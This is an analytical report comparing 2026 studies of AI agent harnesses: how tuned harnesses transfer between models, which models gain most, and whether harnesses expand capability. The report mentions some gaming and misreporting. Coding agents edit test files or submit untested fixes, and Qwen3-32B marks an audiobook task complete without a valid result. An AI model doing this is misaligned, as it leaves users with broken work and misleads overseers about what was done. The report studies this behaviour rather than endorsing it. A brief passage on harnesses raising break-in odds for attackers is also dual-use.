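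The 54% average does not apply to every harness. ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings, and both have regularities that a tuning agent can easily exploit. In the five settings from SWE-bench Verified, overfitting and extra computation together explained only about a tenth of the gain on average. Most of the transfer experiments used coding or command-line tasks, so these two factors may explain less of their gains. Still, in two of the five SWE-bench Verified settings, the tuned harness did worse than the plain one on unseen tasks, even though Ding and colleagues had found no shortcut in it. The loop from Agentic Harness Engineering produced no gain when run with Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench.

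The percentages from Ding and colleagues give a reason to doubt the size of the gains in the table above, but they don't measure portability, because the team did not move harnesses between models. At least one of the twelve lessons in that harness's memory, about cancelling jobs queued above a limit, sounds specific to one task. Zhang and colleagues reran the same loop on their own split of SWE-bench and found that it added nine points on the 50 tuning tasks but only about three on the other 450. If DeepSeek's ten-point gain shrank in the same proportion on new tasks, three to four points would remain. GPT-5.4's gain would presumably shrink too, so the gap might not change much.

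### Whether models do better in their makers' own harnesses

If models were closely fitted to particular harnesses, each should work best in the one its maker built. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests this, though this was not its main subject. The researchers asked five models to improve another agent's harness. Each model worked once in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and once in its maker's own: Claude Code for two Anthropic models, Codex for two OpenAI models and Kimi CLI for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved on hidden tasks.

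There were twenty comparisons across four kinds of task. The shared harness did better in eleven, and the model makers' own harnesses did better in nine. Changing the model moved the score by 0.14 on average, and changing the harness moved it by 0.08.

Some of the differences behind that near-tie are large. When the task was to build an agent for GAIA, the set of assistant questions that Starace also used, both OpenAI models did much better in Codex, by 0.18 and 0.13. Claude Opus 5 did better in the shared harness on all four kinds of task. Kimi K3, the only model of the five from a near follower, did better in Kimi CLI on all four. However, two of those differences are within the noise that Ursekar and colleagues estimated, and each figure averages only two runs. Their experiment also covers only one kind of work, improving harnesses, and OpenCode is a general-purpose tool rather than a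 leader's best harness. With those reservations, the results suggest that some harnesses suit a model better than others, but that the pattern is irregular and a company can't predict it from who wrote the harness.

Whether a harness helps another model may also depend on how that model was trained to reason. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) tuned harnesses on Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran them unchanged on eleven other models. They scored the results as accuracy times a safety score, divided by the logarithm of the tokens used. On that measure, their harnesses beat ten rival methods on seven of the eleven models. The four exceptions were GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all trained to reason at length before answering. On o4-mini, the harnesses scored 0.165, while a plain request to think step by step scored 0.221.

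Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute this mainly to token use. Such models write long chains of reasoning regardless of the harness's instructions, and the harness adds its own tokens. A model that scores poorly on this measure can still be accurate. Even so, leading developers and their close followers now sell mostly models that reason at length, so a harness tuned on a simpler model may be worth less to them than the early transfer results suggest.

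A near follower that joins a pool could add a tool or a list of lessons from the shared code to its own harness and keep it if the score goes up. In the ablation by Lin and colleagues, the memory file alone delivered three-quarters of the full gain, which suggests that adopting selected parts could work about as well as adopting the whole harness. Testing this would mean adding those parts to Kimi CLI and running Kimi K3 on fresh tasks.

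## Which models gain most from a better harness

The second premise is that weak models gain more than strong ones from the same technique. The transfer experiments test this poorly, because the model used for tuning usually had an advantage and few of the others were weak. A better test would use a harness developed for each model from that model's own attempts, and include models that fail nearly every task.

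Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Agentic Harness Engineering, ran a test of this kind in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. Six models worked through three benchmarks: the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas that each need several calls to real online tools, and the 86 tasks of SkillsBench, which range from data analysis to audio. After each batch of tasks, an "evolver" model read the logs and edited the harness for the next batch. It mostly edited *skills*, which are instruction files for one kind of task that a model can load when needed. The tools never changed. Each attempt was scored before the evolver saw its log, so the evolver could not write the answer into the harness in advance.

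### Writing guidance and using it

The design separates two abilities that a single before-and-after score mixes together. For a working model f and an evolver e, the gain is

Δ(f, e) = f's success rate with the harness that e edited − f's success rate with the original harness.

An evolver's score for writing updates is its average Δ across three working models. A working model's benefit is its largest Δ across three evolvers.

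The quality of the updates depended very little on how capable the evolver was. On each benchmark, the best and worst of seven evolvers were at most 3.1 points apart. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, came first on SkillsBench with an average gain of 3.8 points, against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. For a task that involved counting events in a log of computing jobs, these two evolvers wrote skills with the same five steps. Opus got the task partly wrong without a skill but completed it with either one.

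If this holds generally, a lagging developer can write much of its guidance with its own models and would gain less from a pool. But the gains on MCP-Atlas and SkillsBench were small for every evolver, so the evolvers could differ by only a few points. On MCP-Atlas, the best evolver's gain of 3.6 points was still six times the worst evolver's 0.6.

### The models in the middle

Benefit varied much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the models in the middle of the range gained most.

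| Model | Original harness | Best edited harness | Gain (points) | Gap to Opus before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 8.0% | 4.4 | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 40.0% | 19.3 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 42.0% | 15.8 | 48.0 | 34.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 68.4% | 2.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 76.0% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 76.8% | 2.6 | – | – |

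OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B closed more than a quarter of its gap to Opus, and Qwen3-235B closed nearly a third. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but narrowed its gap by less than two points.

These figures measure how much each model gained from its own harness, not how well a harness transfers to other models. The evolver developed each harness from the attempts of the model that used it, so the six models finished with different harnesses. The gains might be smaller if developers pooled their work and all used the same harness.

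Taking the best of three evolvers also inflates the gains a little. On average across the three, GPT-OSS-120B gains 12.7 points, Qwen3-235B 17.9 and Opus 2.4, so the middle models still clearly gain the most. Haiku's gain almost disappears, because two of the three evolvers lowered its score.

How much the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, benefited depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Its success rate more than doubled, and its log-odds gain of 0.85 was similar to those of the middle models (0.71 and 0.94) and six times that of Opus (0.14). For most commercial purposes, percentage points are the better measure, since few customers would pay for an agent that fails 92% of the time. On MCP-Atlas, though, Qwen3-32B gained little by any measure. It rose from 3.6% to 4.6% while Opus rose from 61.0% to 64.6%, so the gap between them widened from 57.4 points to 60.0.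 GPT-OSS-120B again gained most, narrowing its gap with Opus from 33.0 points to 29.6.

SkillsBench is an exception to this pattern. Qwen3-235B rose from 4.7% to 5.8%, a gain of one task, while Opus rose from 25.6% to 31.4%, so the gap between them grew from 20.9 points to 25.6. Haiku started only one task ahead of Qwen3-235B but gained 15.1 points, the most of any model. A low starting score therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, and the weak model that gained most here is from a leading developer.

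### Why the weakest models gain little

Lin, Wu and colleagues found two causes in the SkillsBench logs. One is that weak models often don't load the guidance. Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B loaded at least one skill in about 96% of their attempts, GPT-OSS-120B in 45% and Qwen3-32B in 25%. Part of the problem is formatting. In one attempt, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request in the same action as its analysis and plan, and the harness accepted only requests that stood alone. A developer could fix that by making the harness less strict.

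Weak models also often fail to follow the guidance they load. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the logs with the models' names hidden, found that Opus followed the guidance in 76% of the attempts in which it had loaded a skill, GPT-OSS-120B in 44%, Qwen3-235B in 35% and Qwen3-32B in 14%. Multiplying these rates by the loading rates shows that Opus loaded and followed a skill in about 72% of all its attempts, and Qwen3-32B in less than 4%.

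Qwen3-32B also followed the guidance less as it worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, its adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading it to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. In one task, turning an essay into an audiobook, the skill listed several ways of producing speech in case the first failed. The first failed because a file was missing, and Qwen3-32B marked the task complete without trying the others or producing a valid result.

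These failures don't fully explain the gains. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus. Qwen3-235B loaded a skill almost every time but solved only one more task.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, saw similar failures with human-written skills. They studied 103 tasks that they had selected because skills raised the scores of frontier models much more than those of weak ones (by 29.2 points on average, against 1.2). In 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the model had broken a requirement stated in the skill. Because the researchers selected the tasks this way, the difference in gains is little evidence of which models gain most. Over all 607 of their tasks, every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by capability.

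Strict scoring can also hide what weak models gain. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), access to skills raised every model's partial-credit score by 5.1 to 7.4 points, but stronger models were much more likely to go on to meet every requirement. Whether skills help a weak model therefore depends on whether unfinished work is useful. It usually isn't useful to someone trying to break into a network, but a programmer may be happy to finish the job by hand.

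### The ceiling effect

Strong models gained little partly because they had less room to improve (a *ceiling effect*), but Opus was far from 100%. It failed about 26% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the better harness removed a tenth of those failures, compared with about a quarter of Qwen3-235B's. On SkillsBench, Opus failed three-quarters of the tasks and still gained only 5.8 points.

Strong models probably gain little because training has already taught them much of what the guidance recommends. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that rewarding models for long stretches of work inside a coding harness teaches them what a specialized harness would otherwise provide. This is a hypothesis, since the training methods are not public, but it fits how little Opus and Sonnet gained even though they still failed many tasks.

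Average gains can understate how much strong models can benefit from a better harness. *SKILLS* (2026) tested models on telecommunications work with and without written guidance on each area. Z.ai's GLM-5 Turbo had the highest starting score, 73.0%, and the smallest gain, 5.4 points. On the complex tasks, though, even models with high starting scores gained about 33 points. In one area where GLM-5 Turbo had succeeded every time without guidance, the guidance lowered its score by 25 points.

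Which models gain most also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in a simple harness and an elaborate one. The elaborate harness helped the weaker models most on bug repair, but only the more capable models used it well on larger and more open-ended programming tasks. Starace predicted before his experiment that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness, but his results were mixed. Within Anthropic's models, the harness had a larger effect at the harder level.

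### When the harness does the work

A weak model that can't follow instructions may still do well if the harness leaves it little to do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a study from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four existing tests about what characters in a scene believe or want. Each builder model could check its work on 5% of the questions.

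OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a harness and 91% with the best one from 57 runs, which averaged 76%. In a matched comparison, five builders each wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was stronger on these questions. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 49% to 75% and Gemini from 76% to 87%, so the gap shrank from 27 points to 12.

Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to headroom, the share of questions a model gets wrong without help. Across their runs, headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.75. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a lower starting score increases both headroom and the possible gain. The best evidence for their explanation comes from BigToM, one of the four tests, where the two models had similar starting scores (50% and 49%) and similar gains (39 and 42 points). On the two tests where Gemini started above 80%, its average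 score fell. Every builder lowered Gemini's score on at least one test, but none lowered GPT-5.4-mini's on any.

Many of these harnesses answered the questions with ordinary code instead of the model. In the runs that recorded how each answer was produced, code and fixed rules answered about 94% of BigToM questions. One harness, written by Claude Opus 4.7, answered nearly all 3,900 questions this way and scored 88%. As with the household-chores program, the gap closes because the harness hardly uses the model, which is possible only when the tasks are narrow and regular.

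The gain also depends on how good the builder is. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 88% with harnesses built by GPT-5.5, but only 56% with those built by Grok 0.1, the weakest builder. That spread is ten times as large as the one Lin, Wu and colleagues found between evolvers, probably because builders have a bigger job. An evolver adds a few pages of instructions to a working harness, whereas a builder may have to write a thousand lines of code that correctly works out who saw what. Pooling should therefore help a lagging developer more with complex code than with written guidance.

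*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu et al., 2026) found large gains for weak models on a chemistry task that involved working out which chemicals react to give a particular product. The tailored harness had one tool that proposed candidates from a library of known reactions and others that checked the answer. With this harness, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 50% to 66%, and that of the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 16% to 48%. The weaker model gained twice as many points, which narrowed the gap between them from 34 points to 18.

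### Near followers

The setup in the same study closely resembles the situation a pool would create for a near follower. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote the harnesses and tuned them on Qwen3.5-9B. Ye and colleagues then ran them on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither model had the advantage of having been used for tuning.

| Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
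| Spreadsheets | 76.0% → 77.0% | 83.0% → 84.0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Simulated apps | 75.0% → 91.1% | 96.4% → 94.6% | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| Chemistry | 31.0% → 56.0% | 50.0% → 66.0% | 19.0 | 10.0 |

On average, the gap fell from about 16 points to 7. The largest change came on the simulated apps, where GPT-5.6 Sol was already at the ceiling. In chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol had plenty of room to improve, but DeepSeek's model still gained more. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 tasks or fewer (56 groups of tasks for the apps).

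*TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The title stands for test-time harness evolution, in which a model rewrites its harness while it works through a test. The model can read its own logs but never sees the right answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash did this on 50 database questions, in batches of ten, and its score rose from 12% to 50%. With the resulting harnesses, GPT-5.5 rose from 36% to 68% and MiMo V2.5, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, rose from 32% to 56%. GPT-5.5's lead over MiMo grew from 4 percentage points to 12.

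The choice of questions may explain some of this. Nie and colleagues chose hard questions that the plain harness had repeatedly failed, so no model was near the ceiling and GPT-5.5 had room to improve with better tools. However, its lead grew by only four questions out of 50, and each model ran just once. MiMo also did slightly better with DeepSeek's harnesses than with those it had written for itself (56% against 52%), which is mildly encouraging for followers who want to use each other's work.

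A near follower's models may also respond differently from a leader's small models with similar scores. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that smaller models gained more from skills than larger ones within the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gained only 7.1 points, compared with gains of up to 22 elsewhere in the study, and Nvidia's Nemotron models barely gained. The paper attributes Kimi K2.6's small gain to the model relying on its own abilities and not properly using the guidance.

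*The Harness Effect* (2026), which tested a harness for office work on six models, points the same way. Performance improved in 30 of 48 comparisons and declined in seven. All seven declines were on Flash 3.5, Qwen 3.6 and Z.ai's GLM 5.1, mostly in work that needed a lot of coordination between tools. The harness still cut the cost of running these models by 44–61%, which a company short of chips might value more than a few points in score.

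The large gains that Lin, Wu and colleagues measured for Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B probably overstate what a near follower would get today. Both models date from 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. A developer three to eight months behind in December 2026 has models about as good as those the leaders released between spring and early autumn, so its models are closer to Opus 4.6 than to those in the middle of the table. On familiar coding tasks, it should gain a few points from a better harness, about as many as the leaders would. It could gain considerably more on specialized work like the chemistry tasks, where its models still have low initial scores but are good enough to use the tools.

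### Distant laggards

Developers with much weaker models can get worse results from a good general-purpose harness. When Ye and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, its average over the three sets of tasks fell from 23.3% to 15.9%, and its score on the simulated apps fell from 26.8% to 10.7%. DeepAgents, an open-source harness, lowered the average to 20.5%. The researchers blame the large sets of generic tools and the long context, which a model of this size handles poorly.

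Asking a weak model to check its own work can also backfire. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reviewed each of its steps in the chemistry tasks without any special guidance, its score fell from 16% to 12%. It scored 36% when it reviewed its work with the tailored guidance, and 48% when the same guidance was built into code. The two strongest models in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did slightly better with guided self-review than with the code. A pool whose members tested techniques only on strong models could easily choose the version that works less well for a developer far behind.

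Adapting the guidance to the weak model helps. Yang and colleagues had Kimi K3 rewrite skills for three weak models, with clearer steps and an explicit check at the end, and the models' scores rose by 5.1 to 14.1 points. When the weak models rewrote the skills themselves from the same instructions, their average score fell by about two points. So the weakest developers may need other members of a pool to spend effort rewriting skills for them. Those members might also benefit. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted skills to weak models and found that the new versions also improved the strong model, presumably because they spelled out steps the originals had left implicit.

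A developer that can train its model can also use a tailored harness to produce training data. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol monitor Qwen3.5-9B and, using the tailored harness as a guide, correct its steps before they took effect. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the corrected runs. Its average score in the plain harness rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the original model reached with the tailored harness. In chemistry, the fine-tuned model reached only 30%, against 38% with the harness, because the harness also supplied chemical knowledge that the training had not fully taught.

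A developer far behind the leaders would therefore gain most from a pool that shared narrow, code-heavy tools, or whose members were willing to adapt techniques to its models. The leaders' general-purpose harnesses are probably the most valuable thing they could share with a close follower, but the distant developer's models might perform worse with them than with a plain command line.

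## Whether a better harness lets a weaker model do harder tasks

A better harness can improve a model's *reliability*, so that it succeeds more often on tasks it can already sometimes do, or its *reach*, so that it solves new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first gain elicitation and the second expansion. "Elicitation" commonly has a broader meaning in safety testing.

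Expanding the range of tasks a model can do matters more for competition at the frontier than making it more reliable at tasks it can already do. If only the leader's model can do what a customer needs, that customer has one supplier, and the leader can charge more, however reliably a follower's model fixes routine bugs. Expanding the range also matters more for danger when an attacker can retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. A harness that raises the chance of a successful break-in from 10% to 50% cuts the average number of attempts from ten to two, which saves time and lowers the risk of detection. Raising the chance from zero to 1% makes a break-in possible where no number of attempts would have worked before.

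Repeated failures can't prove that a model has no chance of completing a task. After 64 failures in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 4.6%, and 128 failures lower that bound to about 2.3%. The measured limit of what a model can do therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers ran.

### A small model against a larger one

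Kim and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Claude Opus 5, write up to 40 harnesses for a weak model over 20 rounds. The agent could read the code, scores and logs of its earlier attempts. The researchers chose a harness by its results on separate validation tasks and ran it 64 or 128 times on every test task. They then ran a stronger system in the plain harness, either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning. The comparison favors the follower, because it resembles a follower with a pool's best harness competing against a leader that doesn't use that harness.

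In LawBench, a model reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts the charges.

| System | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, plain harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimized harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, plain harness | 28.0% | 60% |

The small model scores 16 points higher than a model about six times its size on a single attempt. The lead disappears at eleven attempts, and with 64 attempts the small model is 4 points behind.

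Most of the improvement came from the small model more reliably solving cases it could already solve. In the plain harness, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the optimized harness, it solved 49 of those and 7 others at least once. Those 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points it gained on pass@1. The net gain of three cases disappeared when the harness built its memory of worked examples once and reused it, instead of rebuilding it before each attempt as it normally did.

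The small model also trailed the large one at 64 attempts on two other tests, one on diagnosing diseases from symptoms and one on predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. On the chemistry test, it never solved 68 of the 100 problems, even with the optimized harness.

Optimizing a harness can also reduce the number of tasks a model can solve. When Kim and colleagues moved the same optimized harness to three new classification tests, the share of tasks the small model solved within 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than in the plain harness. This was partly because a rule chose the prompt based on the number of possible labels. The rule often chose a prompt that allowed several labels at once, which suits a defendant facing several charges but not a bank customer's question with one right category.

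### How a harness supplies missing information

In these tests, the model works from a fixed input and a set of examples. A harness has more influence when the model must search for information. The questions in HotpotQA, for example, require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and the harness controls how the system writes its search queries.

One question depended on knowing who produced the film *Blow Out*. The plain harness searched once, then used the original question again as its second query. In 128 attempts it never retrieved the article on George Litto, the producer, and the model answered that the sources didn't mention him. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the same model answered correctly in 122.

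Retrying doesn't help when a task needs more rounds of interaction than each attempt allows. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director, which takes two searches because the second needs the name found by the first. An agent that can search only once per attempt will keep failing unless it happens to know the answer. The paper therefore measures success with two budgets, the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction in each.

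A harness can also throw away information the model once had. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, gave a model a fact early in a task and asked for it later, with ten possible answers. With the full history, the model answered correctly in all 200 trials. When the harness deleted old turns, it answered correctly in 15, about as many as guessing would give. When the model could look the fact up again, it did, and it was right every time. He also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four puzzle games, where two harnesses produced scores 63 points apart. Summarizing old turns instead of deleting them closed 86% of that gap, though he ran each version only once per game.

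Of the techniques developers might pool, better search, memory and tools seem most likely to let a weak model do harder tasks. They help most when the model lacks only the right information, and less when the reasoning is too hard for it.

### The hard questions

With either of the two optimized harnesses that Kim and colleagues selected, Qwen3-8B outscored Qwen3-32B on single attempts across HotpotQA as a whole. On the questions the benchmark labels hard, however, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% within 128 attempts in the plain harness and 70.7% or 73.2% in the optimized ones, compared with 78.0% for Qwen3-32B. None of the 40 harnesses from one tuning run enabled Qwen3-8B to match the larger model's coverage at any number of attempts.

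The researchers then tuned again on a set with more hard questions. Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, nearly matching the larger model's 59.5%. The smaller model's coverage at 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, which would make the remaining gap two questions. The 40 harnesses were also tested on the same questions against the same reference scores, so their results are not independent. Better evidence comes from deliberate tuning on hard questions, which improved reliability but not reach.

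One of Kim and colleagues' own results, however, shows that a better harness can let a small model solve more questions than a much larger one. GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized harness solved 89.0% of all the HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B with the plain harness solved 85.3%. Kim and colleagues don't break this result down by difficulty.

Optimized harnesses clearly helped a model solve more of the hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the model operates by writing code. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 82.5% of the hard tasks within 128 attempts in the plain harness, and 88.9% and 92.1% in the two optimized harnesses. But it also reached 92.1% in the plain harness at high effort. A developer with enough chips could therefore get the same result without anyone else's techniques by letting its model think for longer.

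### Mistakes a model knows how to avoid

Much of what a harness adds to programming work is more mundane. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied one automatic tuning method to three models and eight programming languages. For each pairing of model and language, the model spent three rounds repairing bugs, reading the logs of its failures and editing its own harness. The paper then compared the tuned harnesses on new bugs with a minimal harness and with mini-SWE-agent, a public harness written by people. The average success rates across the eight languages were as follows.

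| Model | Minimal harness | mini-SWE-agent | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.3% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5% | 36.1% | 34.8% |

DeepSeek's model gained 19 points over the minimal harness but only about 3 over one that anybody can download.

Yang, Yang and colleagues found that models often made three errors that a simple rule could prevent: they edited test files, submitted code that didn't compile, or submitted a fix without running the test it was supposed to pass. Of the 256 bugs that a model solved more often with its tuned harness, 88% had previously failed with an edited test file or a broken build. In C++, many of Haiku's rejected fixes were already correct, but the grader gave them zero because Haiku had added tests that conflicted with the grader's. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning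 the benchmark's rules, which is of little value to customers.

GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing in any language, although it was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent. It rarely made these avoidable errors. It mostly failed because it couldn't find the faulty code or write a correct fix, and no instruction in the harness changed that. None of the three models improved in Python, where they already followed the rules. Yang, Yang and colleagues conclude that the harnesses helped models use abilities they already had, and found no case among the errors they could detect where a harness had extended those abilities.

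The rules carried over fairly well between programming languages. The researchers ran DeepSeek's model with harnesses tuned for one language on tasks in another, in 20 pairings of five languages. The harness helped in 18 of them and on average delivered 63% of the gain from one tuned for the target language. The worst result came from using a JavaScript harness on TypeScript. That harness didn't separately check that the code would compile, and TypeScript programs can pass their tests but fail the compiler's type check.

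A list of ten general rules, such as leaving the test files alone and running the failing test before submitting, worked as well as a tailored harness on Go and JavaScript. On Java, C++ and TypeScript, the list gave 48–68% of the tailored gain, because those languages also needed specific build commands and file conventions. Developers could easily pool the ten rules, but they could also easily rediscover them on their own. When the researchers let other models tune the Go harness, DeepSeek's model scored 34.2% with the harness tuned by the small GPT-OSS-20B and 35.6% with the one tuned by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

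On such tasks, repeated attempts can raise scores about as much as tuning the harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models and an equal budget for each method. With tests available to identify a correct answer, five independent attempts in the starting harness solved 82% of the tasks on average, while five rounds of harness tuning solved 79%. When the researchers tuned the harness on some tasks and tested it on others, the average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. The edits to the harness were sensible, but the models kept failing a core of hard tasks.

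### Unfamiliar games

Better harnesses have extended what models can do most impressively on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must work out. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with a human. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra on the 25 public games. They started with each company's own coding harness, then used a simplified version of VISTA, a harness with tools for inspecting images and recalling past screens. Finally, they let the models add notes, skills and tools to VISTA during play.

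| Harness | Opus 4.8 score | Terra score | Opus levels per game | Terra levels per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own | 44.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Simplified VISTA | 43.3 | 21.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| VISTA with self-written tools | 77.5 | 38.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The games have 7.3 levels on average. Terra completed more levels with the best harness than Opus did in Claude Code, but it used so many actions that it still scored lower.

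The gap between Opus's and Terra's scores fell from about 40 points to 22 when both models used simplified VISTA. It went back up to 39 when they could also add their own notes, skills and tools, which raised Opus's score by 34 points and Terra's by 17. Developers who pool their techniques could share VISTA with a lagging developer, but not the stronger model's skill at extending it.

In a game called tr87, Terra misjudged the size of small symbols and couldn't compare them reliably. When it could only keep notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions. It had lacked an accurate view of the screen, much as Qwen3-8B had lacked the article on George Litto.

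Such gains can be very task-specific. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 when given a handcrafted harness, but scored 0% on another game, bp35, with or without it. Wang and colleagues found no harness that got either of their models above 9 points on bp35.

People have so far been better than models at designing these harnesses. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that human-guided designs reach the full score of 100 on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while Sol scores 38.3 in a simple harness. In the paper's own experiment, models built harnesses and revised them twice, using five of the games. On the other twenty, the revisions added 2.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. If this is typical, developers would gain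 more from pooling human design know-how than from pooling an automatic tuning method. However, the designers could study the public games, and their perfect scores come from two strong models, so these results don't show how a lagging developer's model would perform with the same designs.

### How a better harness compares with a better model

Guo and colleagues collected public scores for different models in the same harness and for the same model in different harnesses. On the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in a version of SWE-agent raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Depending on the harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, and GPT-4o between 23.2% and 38.8%. Newer models varied less. In open harnesses, scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that range is due to the difference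 between the two models.

The companies' own harnesses did slightly better. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, about three points above the best open harness, and the gap for Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points. These gaps give a rough estimate of what a leader's private know-how could add on familiar coding tasks, although the companies may also have used more computing power on each attempt.

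Harnesses make a bigger difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5 scored 35.2% in Terminus 2, a fairly simple harness, and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in Terminus 2 raised the score to 54.0%, so the better harness improved the score about three-quarters as much as the newer model did. Among 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median difference between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. A developer would gain that much only by switching from the worst harness to the best.

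On WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, GPT-4o scored 54.6% in a specialized harness, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2% in a general one. With its own specialized harness, Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.6%. A better harness can make up for an older model, but only until the newer model's developer also gets a good harness, as it would if developers pooled their elicitation techniques.

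Guo and colleagues warn that most of these scores come from separate public reports that used different prompts, budgets and settings. The scores are also average success rates, so they can't show whether a better harness lets a model do harder tasks or only makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already do.

### Whether reliability can turn into reach

A developer can turn a temporary gain in reliability into a permanent one by training its model on the model's own successful runs. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each training example takes a hundred runs on average. A harness that raises the success rate to 20% cuts that to five. The trained model may then complete tasks it used to fail, which would produce examples for another round of training. Kim and colleagues note that even rare successes on previously unsolved tasks can provide a starting point for further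 search or learning. Ye and colleagues have shown one step of this process. They nearly doubled Qwen3.5-9B's score in a plain harness by training it on runs corrected with the help of a tailored harness.

This is a good reason not to dismiss reliability, but the process needs successes to learn from and an easy way to recognize them. Tests can check a program, and a hacking exercise ends when the model finds the hidden text, but good legal advice is much harder to verify automatically. On LawBench, the optimized harness would mostly supply more correct answers to the 49 cases the small model could already solve, plus some to the 7 new ones and none to the 44 the model never solved. Training on the solved cases might still help with the others, though reinforcement learning researchers disagree about how often that happens.

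Leaders can run the same loop, starting from successes on harder tasks. A near follower with its own training staff and enough chips could use a pooled harness this way and perhaps keep pace. A distant laggard's model may succeed at hard tasks too rarely to start the loop.

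## Whether fine-tuning methods carry over between models

A follower can run a harness the day it receives it, but to use a fine-tuning method it must train its own model on its own chips. The result also depends on what that model learned earlier. Experiments on harnesses therefore can't settle the fourth premise, that fine-tuning behaves the same way as harness work.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

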